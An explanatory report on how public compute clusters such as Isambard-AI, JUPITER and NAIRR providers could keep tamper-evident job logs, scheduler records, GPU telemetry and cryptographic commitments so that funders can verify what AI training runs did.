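# Tamper-resistant workload logs and verifiable training records on public compute clusters

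## Public computing clusters and what a training run leaves behind

A public cluster is a supercomputer, or a large group of linked graphics processors (GPUs), that a state pays for and many outside users share. Universities and companies train AI models on these clusters, often free of charge and usually under conditions, and a government may later have to show what a project trained there. A verifiable training record lets outsiders check this without relying only on the developer's word. It combines logs of the computing jobs with a record of the training itself, in a form that makes later tampering detectable.

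The *operator* runs the cluster and controls its hardware and system software. The *developer* trains the model using an *allocation*, which is a grant of a stated amount of cluster time to one project, subject to conditions. Operators usually measure that time in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). The *verifier* later checks the developer's or operator's claims, and might be a funding agency, an auditor or another government.

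### Who owns the machines and who grants the time

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computers, data and software from federal, academic and private-sector providers. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in 2024 and counts over 800 research projects since. In September 2026 the foundation announced an operations centre to coordinate the providers and run a national portal. The award for the centre, $35 million over five years, went to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with its counterpart in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). NAIRR still lacks permanent status, though MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it formally. Each provider presumably keeps its own job logs, so a verifier may have to ask several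 operators about a single NAIRR project.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is more compact. Users access it through Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page. The government's June 2026 guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, says Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation that counted 414 projects at 43 universities and found that demand was starting to strain capacity.

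The *AI open access call* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funder, shows how a large British compute allocation is made. The call closed in July 2026. A project lead asks for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, over 6 or 12 months, and lists every team member who will use the machine. UKRI checks eligibility, then applicants review up to five of one another's proposals each, and the scores sort the proposals into tiers. The top tier is allocated hours first, with a partial lottery if there aren't enough, and the middle tier may enter a draw for what remains. UKRI and the business department make the final decision. Successful applicants receive an offer letter and accept its terms by logging in and using the machine. Usage quotas then apply, and the state may pause a project for urgent national work.

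Bristol's supercomputing centre, BriCS, runs Isambard-AI, but its *Applying for Access* tells prospective users that outside bodies allocate the time and that the centre may not grant or extend it. A verifier therefore needs both the funder's record of a project's purpose and conditions and the operator's evidence of what ran.

In Europe the buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and member states jointly fund supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists twelve machines so far. The largest is JUPITER, which the Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates in Germany. It ranks fifth in the world in the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027. The cloud company OVHcloud and the AI company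 Domyn are both attempting to train frontier-class models on JUPITER, according to The Standard's *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions* (2026).

Companies can get access to a public cluster within days. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, small companies and start-ups get one to three months on a machine, first come, first served, sometimes within two working days. *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from LUMI, the EuroHPC machine in Finland, describes a Fast Lane for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four working days, and a Large Scale route for bigger requests. Four days leave little time to ask what a model is for, so anyone who wants to know later will have to rely mostly on evidence from the run itself.

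### From job script to output

After receiving an allocation, the developer logs in, copies code and data to the cluster's shared storage, and writes a job script, a short text file that names the project account, the number of nodes, a time limit and the commands to run. A node is one server, typically with four or eight GPUs. The developer submits the script to the scheduler, the program that divides the machine among jobs. The scheduler checks that the account may use the hours, queues the job, and starts the commands once enough nodes are free. The job writes its output to shared storage as it runs. When the commands finish or the time limit expires, the scheduler frees the nodes and records the end time and exit status, and the cluster charges the hours to the allocation.

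The *job record* is everything the cluster logs during a run (account, times, nodes, programs, hardware use). The output files belong to the developer, who copies the interesting ones elsewhere. The operator does not see what happens to those copies.

A training run can span several jobs. If the operator caps jobs at 24 hours, a 66-hour run needs at least three, and each job after the first resumes from a file that the previous one saved. Crashes add more jobs. The job record alone may not show which jobs belong to the same run, so somebody has to keep a record of the training as well.

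### Inside a training run

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from initial weights $\theta_0$, which the training program either loads from an earlier model or draws from a random-number generator. If it draws them, a starting number called the seed determines their values. The training text is by then a long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

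The program then repeats one step many times over. It takes the next batch of tokens, $B_t$, has the model predict each token from those before it, and computes the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. From the loss it works out the gradient $g_t = \nabla L(\theta_{t-1}; B_t)$, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would grow if that weight grew. A rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into new weights. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

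$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how fast the averages forget, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The formulas leave out some corrections that real implementations add.)

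Somebody who has only the weights $\theta_t$ cannot continue the run exactly, because the next update also depends on the averages $m_t$ and $v_t$. A *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, therefore usually includes the optimizer's state too. A checkpoint meant for an exact restart also includes the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. The last checkpoint holds the final weights, and a developer who releases a model normally releases only those.

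Each state in a training run is computed from the previous state, the next batch and the settings, so a verifier with one checkpoint and the right data can recompute the next stretch of training and compare the result with the recorded one. The two will often differ slightly, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently.

### A run in numbers

The running example is a developer who trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs.

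| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Sustained speed | 512 × 989 TFLOP/s × 40% | 2.03 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Duration | compute ÷ speed | about 66 hours |
| Cluster time | 512 × duration | about 33,700 GPU-hours |
| Steps | 1 trillion ÷ 4 million tokens per batch | 250,000 |
| Time per step | duration ÷ steps | about 0.95 seconds |
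| Full checkpoint | 8 billion × 14 bytes | 112 GB |
| Weights alone | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a TFLOP is a trillion of them. The factor 6 is a rule of thumb. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition), and computing the gradient takes about four more. The H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 TFLOP/s, which no real run sustains because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other. The 40% is an assumed but ordinary figure. The 14 bytes are a 2-byte working copy of each weight, a more precise 4-byte copy, and 4 bytes for each of Adam's two averages. Across all parameters, this state exceeds the 80 GB of memory on one H100, so the program has to split it across chips.

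This run would fit EuroHPC's Fast Lane. In Britain it would exceed the 20,000 GPU-hour limit of AIRR's Rapid Access route but fall short of the open access call's 50,000 minimum. Trial runs and restarts could easily bring the total up to that minimum.

GPU-hours limit the computation only loosely. At full peak, 33,700 GPU-hours could yield 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, two and a half times what the example needs. A verifier who sees only the hours cannot rule out a model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens.

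Storage limits how often a training run can save checkpoints. Saving one every 1,000 steps, or about every 16 minutes, produces 250 checkpoints totaling 28 terabytes, which is manageable. Saving one at every step would take 28 petabytes, more than the 20 petabytes that EuroHPC JU lists for JUPITER's entire flash partition.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A developer can commit to 28 terabytes of data without handing it over, by filing hashes of it. A *cryptographic hash function* $H$ turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and no known method can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Hashes of all 250,000 steps would take up only 8 megabytes, so most of the work is in computing them. If the developer files the hash of a checkpoint today and produces the checkpoint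 next year, the verifier can hash it again and compare the two hashes to check that it is the same file.

However, hashes only match if the files are exactly the same. Changing one bit produces a completely different hash, so the hashes of two checkpoints that differ only by rounding look as unrelated as those of two different models. This is a constant problem when checking a training run by recomputing it.

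A *digital signature* links a file to a key. The signer holds a private key $sk$ and publishes a matching public key $pk$. The signer computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, x)$ for a message $x$, and anyone can run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, x, \sigma)$, which accepts only if $\sigma$ matches both the message and the key. In practice, the signature covers a hash of the file. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message without the private key. An operator's signature on a job record therefore shows that someone with the operator's key signed those exact bytes, assuming the key had not leaked. It does not show that the record is true or when it was signed.

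A *commitment* is a short value that fixes data without revealing it. The developer picks a long random number $r$ and publishes $c = H(r \,\|\, x)$, the hash of $r$ and the data $x$ joined together. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals $x$ and $r$, and the verifier recomputes $c$. The developer cannot open $c$ to any other data (a property called *binding*), and $c$ by itself reveals nothing about $x$ (*hiding*). Hiding requires the random number because, without it, an outsider could hash likely candidates until one matched if $x$ were a learning rate or a well-known public dataset. In the running example, the developer could commit to the order of the trillion tokens before the first step, and could not afterwards claim to have planned on a different dataset. A commitment to a false statement is still valid, because a commitment only prevents the developer from changing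 the statement later.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

The idea of combining these parts into a checkable history of a training run owes much to arms control. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how governments could verify that nobody, including another government, was using large stocks of AI chips to train models in breach of agreed rules. He drew on the precedent of nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or for bombs and inspectors have to tell which. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model that took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train, twelve times as much as the running example.

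His design starts with the chip's firmware, the low-level software built into the device. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The moments have to be random because a cheater who knew the schedule could load fake weights just in time. The chip's owner keeps the copy. The chip stores a hash of the copy in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends the hash with its signature to a server that the verifier trusts.

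A fragment of weights means little on its own, so the owner would also keep a *training transcript* of the settings and random seed, the sequence of training data, and intermediate checkpoints. For every hash in a chip's log, the owner would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Shavit considered it plausible but unproven that a false transcript leading to the same weights would be very hard to find. He listed transcript checking, a variant of an earlier idea called proof-of-learning, among the problems still to solve.

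The last part was to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could train on hardware the inspectors didn't know about. Inspectors would then visit a random sample. For an owner of 1,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that inspectors would need 243 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP), but only 7 for a run about thirty times larger. Smaller runs are harder to find, and the running example is smaller than any he listed.

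Much of that difficulty disappears on a public cluster. The operator knows where every chip is and which account had it at any hour, and the developer only rents time and never touches the hardware. Shavit had to assume that the owner had unlimited physical access to the chips, because his system had to show that no forbidden run had taken place on any of them. A funding agency asking about one allocation usually starts from a run that everyone agrees took place, and wants to know what that run did.

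## Deciding what the record must prove, and against whom

A funding agency that asks what a run did could mean several things, and some take far more work to answer than others. The cluster's ordinary logs already record which account held which GPUs on a given night. To show which text a model was trained on, the developer has to plan and store a record and hand over part of it. Before anyone designs such a record, the agency has to decide which claims the record must support and who might want to falsify it.

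### Seven claims, from easy to hard

A verifier can draw on five kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from those that require the fewest resources to those that require the most. *Self-report* is the developer's own statement. An *operator log* is the cluster's own job record. *Attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which firmware and software a machine loaded. *Re-execution* means checking a stretch of training by recomputing it. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs.

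The table gives the weakest evidence that would do for each claim, if the developer may be lying and the operator is honest.

| Claim | Weakest evidence that would do | What the verifier still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the machine | Operator log | Nobody shared the login |
| How much compute the project used | Operator log | Little, if a ceiling is enough |
| What kind of work it was | Operator log with hardware measurements | The developer did not disguise the work |
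| Which code ran | Operator's hash of the program files at launch (attestation if the operator is in doubt) | The program did not fetch other code later |
| Which data went in | Commitment before the run, plus re-execution of samples | The stretches nobody re-ran resemble the ones somebody did |
| Which weights came out | Operator's hash of the last checkpoint, plus re-execution or proof | The starting weights were the declared ones |
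| That the developer trained nothing else | Operator log of the whole allocation, plus re-execution or proof for every large job | No training took place elsewhere |

Self-report appears nowhere in the middle column, although it is most of what public clusters currently ask for.

Operators can establish which accounts used a cluster, and for how many hours, from logs they already keep. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such usage and billing records as deployable today, but limited to a single provider's machines.

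The kind of work is harder to establish, and money can depend on it. In its open access call, UKRI lets free compute make up as much as 70% of a small company's eligible project costs if the project is industrial research, but only 45% if it is experimental development. A start-up therefore has a reason to describe product development as research. Hardware measurements would be little help here. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but both of the start-up's labels describe AI training, and the GPUs would look equally busy under either. (Nobody has systematically tested those classifiers on work that a developer has deliberately disguised, either.)

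Much of the evidence about code, data and weights starts with the developer. A developer could commit to a clean dataset before the run and then train on another one. Re-execution catches this because different data produce different weights. The operator can hash the last checkpoint as the job writes it, which fixes the file's contents, but the job could have copied that file in from elsewhere, so someone still has to show that the training run produced it.

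The last claim is negative, so the verifier has to account for all of the developer's compute. Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model has an allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours, and the run accounts for about 33,700 of them. The other 16,300 may well have gone on trial runs and crashes, but at the same efficiency they would also be enough to train a second model of that size on about 480 billion tokens. Even if the verifier can explain every job, that covers only this cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over several data centres with little loss of efficiency.

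### Four adversaries

On a shared cluster, it is more useful to sort adversaries by what they can access than by their resources. Ansari sorts them by resources, into commercial actors, non-state groups and nation-states.

A careless developer isn't trying to deceive anyone. They overwrite checkpoints to save space, forget which dataset version they used, or change a setting halfway through without recording it. Automatic recording solves most of these problems and needs little cryptography.

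A lying developer controls the code, the data and every file the job writes, and can prepare a false training transcript at leisure. But they normally can't edit the scheduler's records, because an ordinary user account lacks the permissions. The verifier should therefore compare the developer's claims with records the developer couldn't write to.

The verifier doesn't need to catch every lie. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies an idea from cryptography, the *covert adversary*, who cheats only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. Checks deter such a person when

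$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the expected gain. If getting caught costs five times what the cheating would bring in, any detection rate above 20% is enough. On a public cluster, $C$ is mostly the loss of future access. That is a serious threat to a university group with no other machine, and a much milder one to a company that can rent the same GPUs commercially.

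A hash mismatch can result from fraud, a software bug or a flipped bit in memory, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya, who writes about rival states, wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for escalating disclosure and investigation. A funding agency needs a smaller version of this procedure, or its staff will either ignore failed checks or accuse honest researchers.

A system administrator or other insider at the operator could do things the developer can't, such as delete a job from the log, move hours from one project to another, or copy a company's weights and sell them. Keeping copies of the log outside the operator makes alterations easier to detect, but each copy gives another person something to leak. Storing hashes outside and the underlying files inside avoids much of this tradeoff.

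The hardest case is a developer and an operator acting together. They can write a false job record and a false training transcript that agree with each other, so comparing the two would not expose the deception. The verifier needs something that neither of them controls, such as a commitment that an outside body received before or during the run, attestation keys from the chip's manufacturer, or a check of the computation itself. Collusion is much more plausible when a state-backed company trains on a state-funded cluster and the verifier is another government than it is for a university project.

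### The state as landlord

Other treaty proposals, like Shavit's, treat the hardware's owner as the suspect. Cankaya's design captures evidence through taps on the data centre's network cables. It treats whoever owns and operates the machines as the party under inspection, and assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. The inspectors are also suspects, since they might want to steal weights and code. Much of the design is therefore physical security, including watching who enters the building and inspecting seals and cabling.

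On a public cluster, the state owns the machines, and the suspect is usually a user with no physical access to them. A funding agency that trusts the cluster's operator therefore faces little risk of physical tampering, but a hostile user can still attack the software from inside a job.

On a public cluster, the state keeps records that may be evidence in disputes to which it is a party. Suppose the funder accuses a company of training a model outside its approved project, and the company replies that the disputed jobs belonged to another account. The best evidence is the log kept by the operator, which depends on the funder's money. Or suppose the company suspects that a cluster employee copied its weights. Only the suspect's colleagues could check the access logs.

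These situations can realistically arise under current contracts. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, the university may suspend a user's access if the university or UKRI believes the user is breaking the terms. The university accepts no liability for lost or corrupted files and caps its total liability for most other things at £1,000. A developer working under these terms would want signed copies of its job records as each job ends, because it is too late to ask for them once a dispute has started.

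EuroHPC's machines have several public owners, which may help with verification. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources highly verifiable even today, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared asset. But the members are states, so a start-up with a six-month allocation has no seat on the board. One organisation also still runs each machine and writes its logs.

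### What current terms require

Isambard-AI's users may use the machine only for the project they described when they applied. They must also give the University of Bristol information about their "Material" when it reasonably asks, so that it can check whether they are complying. The term covers the software and data that users bring and the results they compute, so presumably it includes checkpoints. The university may pass what it learns to UKRI or, where the law requires, to other authorities. But the terms don't require users to log training runs, or to keep code, data or checkpoints for any length of time, so a developer may have nothing to hand over. The university makes no backups of user data, so records can also be lost by accident.

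The grant that paid for the machine has stricter conditions. Under the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, UKRI may inspect financial and other records to verify how the university spent the grant, and may ask for information on outputs and outcomes for seven years after the grant ends. But these duties fall on the university, and the grant's definition of the project expressly excludes users' research on the machine. An inspector could therefore confirm that the university bought and ran a supercomputer but learn very little about what anyone trained on it.

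UKRI's published open access call adds no duty to log, report or retain anything about a run, though an individual offer letter could. In its *Cloud access call*, the government plans to use surveys and interviews to collect information on progress and outputs from its pilot of commercial cloud access. Outside evaluators will aggregate and anonymise the answers before the business department sees them, unless a participant agrees otherwise. This is reasonable for judging whether a programme works, but aggregated, anonymised answers are useless for checking a particular project.

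According to EuroHPC JU, users of its AI Factories generally commit to acknowledging the resources in their publications, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a report once the allocation ends. One call gave project leaders three months to submit the report, on a standard template, with their results and qualitative feedback on using the machine (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Allocations under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) last six months. If the same deadline applied, a report could arrive nine months after access began, long after a 66-hour run had ended. None of these reporting duties requires a verifiable record, so a project leader could meet them with a dishonest summary that looks the same as an honest one.

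In the United States, the records a NAIRR user must keep probably vary by provider. A requirement covering every project would have to be part of the NAIRR award.

### The EU AI Act's documentation duties

The EU AI Act requires more detail than cluster operators do, but not better evidence. The provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, whoever puts it on the market) must write technical documentation that includes the compute used in training and the type and origin of the training data, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation. Bristol also requires Isambard-AI users to comply with the Act where relevant.

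The provider writes this documentation about itself. Ansari finds the same reliance on self-reported compute in the EU, in Britain and in the US executive order revoked in January 2025. None of the three created an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

That matters most near a threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A provider slightly above the threshold has an incentive to report a figure slightly below it to avoid these duties.

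A public cluster could supply the missing check quite cheaply. The largest allocation in UKRI's open access call is 1.4 million GPU-hours on GH200 chips, whose GPUs have about the same peak speed as an H100. At full peak in 16-bit arithmetic, that allocation yields

$$1.4 \times 10^{6} \times 3600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

or half the threshold. The operator's log of hours would be enough to show that a model trained this way, entirely within one such allocation, stayed under the line. It would not help if the developer had done half the training somewhere else first. For data, the operator has no comparable number to offer.

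### Choices that cannot wait

If the operator keeps its logs, a verifier can still look up years later which accounts used the cluster and for how many hours. But by default, nothing on the cluster preserves a record of the data and weights involved.

Take the seed that shuffles the training data. The same trillion tokens in another order produce different weights, so a verifier who lacks the order cannot repeat even one stretch of the run. Guessing is rarely practical. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the verifier holds two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and has nothing else to compare against, testing each guess takes about 16 minutes on all 512 GPUs, and trying them all would take around 130,000 years. (Plenty of developers set the seed to 0 or 42, so it might be worth trying those first.)

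No one can work backwards from the released model either. To undo the last training step, the verifier would need the gradient at the previous weights, which are the weights the verifier is trying to recover, and the optimizer averages, which the developer normally doesn't release. Once a developer deletes the intermediate checkpoints, the verifier can recover them only by repeating the training from the start, which requires the seed, the data and the code.

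The agency and the developer need to agree before the first job on what the training program will save, how often, who will hold the hashes, and how many years the developer must keep the files. In the running example, the checkpoints take up about 28 terabytes, which the developer should know when applying for storage. The offer letter is the obvious place to set out these duties, because the developer receives it before getting access to the machine.

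## Recording jobs: scheduler logs, process records and hardware telemetry

The developer has to agree in advance to save checkpoints and the data order, but the operator can record jobs without the developer's help. The scheduler already records who held which nodes and when. With extra software, the operator can also record which programs ran there and the load on the GPUs. A verifier usually needs all three records, because a power reading doesn't identify the user and a scheduler entry contains little information about the program.

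### The scheduler's accounts

Slurm, an open-source scheduler, manages the queue on LUMI and many other public clusters. According to SchedMD, the company that maintains it, Slurm records a main entry for each job and further entries for its steps, the separate tasks that the job launches. The Slurm manuals published by Debian (a version of Linux) and LLNL (a US national laboratory) list dozens of fields that an operator can print for each job. The table shows the most useful ones for the first job of the 8-billion-parameter run. It assumes eight GPUs per node and a 24-hour limit on jobs, so the run takes three jobs.

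| Field | Entry for the first job | What it tells the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Account, User | The project's account and one login | Whose allocation the cluster charged |
| Submit, Start, End | Three dates and times | When the job waited and when it ran |
| Elapsed | 1-00:00:00 | It ran for a full day |
| NodeList, AllocTRES | 64 named nodes, 512 GPUs | Which hardware it held |
| State, ExitCode | TIMEOUT and a number | It hit the time limit before finishing |
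| ConsumedEnergy | A total in joules, if the nodes measure it | Roughly how active the nodes were |

Multiplying each job's number of GPUs by its elapsed time and adding up the three jobs gives the 33,700 GPU-hours. A job's name is much less useful, since the user chooses it and can call any job "test".

Slurm can hold records of several jobs with the same job number, and its accounting tool returns only the latest unless the user requests duplicates. A verifier should therefore identify each job by both its number and its submission time.

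By default, ordinary users see only their own jobs in the accounting records, while the system administrator sees everyone's. A developer can therefore export the entries for their own run as soon as it ends, in case of a later dispute. An outside verifier has to ask the operator for the entries and trust that the operator has not omitted or altered any.

Slurm also records the resources a job reserved but not how much of them it used, as Navify's *SLURM Usage Tracking & Reporting* explains. A job that reserves 512 GPUs and leaves them idle for a day has almost the same entry as one that trains on them all day.

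### From GPU-hours to a ceiling on compute

Reserved hours still limit how much computation a job could have done. For the example's 33,700 GPU-hours, the maximum is the $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP worked out earlier, 2.5 times the $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP that the developer declares. The log does not establish a minimum, because the GPUs could have sat idle.

The verifier can also use the GPU-hours to calculate how efficient the run must have been if the declaration is true. Dividing the declared compute by the ceiling gives 40%, which is ordinary. If the developer had declared the same run but used 80,000 GPU-hours, the implied efficiency would be 17%, and the verifier should ask why it was so low. Crashes and slow code are the likely answers, though a second, undeclared model would look the same in these accounts. If the developer claimed to have needed only 12,000 GPU-hours, the implied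 efficiency would be 112%, so some part of the declaration must be wrong.

The ceiling also depends on the number format, because chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites Nvidia figures for the A100, the generation before the H100, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The same doubling on the H100s would raise the example's ceiling to $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, five times the declared amount. Some developers now do part of their training in 8-bit formats, so the operator shouldn't assume 16 bits without asking.

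*Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that GPUs on SURF Lisa, a Dutch national cluster that also runs Slurm, drew on average between 23% and 34% of their maximum power, depending on their position in the node. The average probably includes hours when no job was running, and power is only a rough proxy for arithmetic, but the finding suggests that estimates of arithmetic based on reserved hours alone will often be much too high.

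### Which programs ran

An operator can find out what a job did with its nodes by recording each program start. The usual method uses a Linux feature that loads a small extra library into a program as it launches. XALT, a tool that several supercomputing centres use, works this way. According to its documentation, XALT also hooks into the linker, the tool that assembles a program from its parts, to record how the user built the program. TACC, the Texas centre that co-developed XALT, says that XALT writes each of these events to a database.

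XALT records the program's location, its exact hash, the libraries it loaded and, for Python programs, the packages it imported. At Indiana University, Davis compared the command-line settings in these records with what the same users had requested from Slurm. Administrators at SURF Lisa searched XALT's records for libraries such as PyTorch, the most common toolkit for training neural networks, and concluded that over 90% of the jobs on the GPU nodes were machine learning.

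ALCF's *XALT* describes some gaps in the records on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. XALT writes a record when a program starts and another when it ends, but a program that crashes leaves no end record. When a job runs many copies of a program that work together, XALT records only one. The example run would probably have 512 copies, one per GPU, so the verifier would see one and have to assume that the other 511 were the same.

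Another problem with exact hashes is that they no longer identify a program once the user has fixed a typo and rebuilt it, though they work well when the user reruns the same program with different input. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) tried a tool of the same name on LUMI. It computes *fuzzy hashes*, which stay similar when the files are similar. Security companies have used fuzzy hashes for years to recognise new versions of old malware.

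Roughly speaking, a fuzzy hashing program cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on the file's content, so that inserting a line near the beginning doesn't shift every later cut. It hashes each chunk and joins the short results into one string. To compare two files, it counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one string into the other, and converts the count into a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical). The operator can therefore compare programs without keeping copies of them.

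Twelve LUMI users volunteered to load SIREN in their jobs between December 2024 and March 2025. They ran 13,448 jobs and about 2.3 million processes (a process is one running copy of a program). One user ran 1.7 million of these processes, all system commands, such as those that create and delete folders. An operator recording every process needs to filter out much of this, so SIREN collects less about system programs.

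One program in the data had a name and location that gave no clue to what it was. Jakobsche and colleagues compared six of its fuzzy hashes with those of the known programs. The hashes covered the file itself, the readable text inside it, its function names, the compilers that built it, the libraries it loaded and the software modules active at the time. One copy of ICON, a weather and climate code, scored 100 on all six. Some other versions of ICON scored 0 on the raw file but still scored 82 on function names. This matters because the users' ICON runs involved 175 different program files, which exact hashes would have listed as 175 unrelated programs. (The label "ICON" itself came from file names, but the program also loaded climate libraries, which makes the identification fairly convincing.)

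SIREN collects nothing from inside containers, which are packages that bundle a program with its software environment, and developers often train models in containers. It also misses programs that have all their libraries built in, because they load none at launch. The collecting code runs inside the user's process, and on LUMI the user has to switch it on. This works for software statistics but is poorly suited to checking on users who don't want to be checked. In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba mention an alternative in which the scheduler runs a script before each job and collects the program file itself, so the operator, not the user, decides what to record.

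Their own experiment tested whether a classifier could label programs from fuzzy hashes alone. They took 5,333 program files of 92 types from a cluster at the University of Basel, trained the classifier on about half and tested it on the rest. The test files included 852 from types it had never seen, which it was supposed to label "unknown". The classifier achieved a macro F1 score of 90%, a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of each type that it found, counting every type equally. However, administrators had installed all of this software, and nobody had tried to make any of it hard to recognise.

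A fuzzy hash is less informative for AI training than for climate models. Nearly everyone trains with Python and PyTorch, so the program file is just a standard Python interpreter. SIREN also hashes the user's script, and can show that this week's script closely resembles last week's. But developers often keep the model's size, the learning rate and the location of the data in separate settings files, which the script's hash doesn't cover, so two runs with the same script could produce entirely different models.

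### Measuring the GPUs

An operator can monitor Nvidia GPUs through a software library called NVML. It can read nine values for each GPU: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic into and out of the chip. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the job. For the example run, that comes to 1.1 billion readings, or about 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, which is far less than the 28 terabytes of checkpoints.

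A hardware reading is evidence about a project only if the operator matches it with the scheduler's log. Chu and colleagues did this for SURF Lisa. They took each job's nodes, start time and end time from Slurm, then attached every reading taken from those nodes between those times. Readings were 30 seconds apart, so very short jobs could fall between two of them, but such jobs made up less than 0.1% of total running time.

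The busyness figure gives the share of time in which the GPU was running any program, so a GPU can show 100% while doing arithmetic at a small fraction of its peak speed. Nvidia's more detailed monitoring tool, DCGM, can measure the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training. If that activity averaged 45% over the example run, the verifier could estimate the compute at about $5.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP instead of knowing only that it was below $1.2 \times 10^{23}$.

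A minute of readings can be enough to guess the type of neural network being trained, if the user isn't hiding anything. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used 3,430 labelled training jobs covering 26 types of network. Their best classifier identified the right type 93% of the time from a minute in the middle of the job. The best result from the first minute was 83%, perhaps because many jobs look alike while they load data at the start.

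All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current GPUs have no tamper-evident usage log and that whoever controls the host machine can reset or forge the counters. On a public cluster the operator controls the host, so the counters are reasonable evidence against a developer who lies but weak evidence if the operator is lying.

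### Telling training from other work

Training leaves a physical trace because it takes about three times as much computation per token as *inference* (running a finished model to get answers) and includes an optimizer update, which inference lacks.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the nine NVML readings could identify training. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees (here 400) vote, to decide whether each 30-second window showed training. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't seen.

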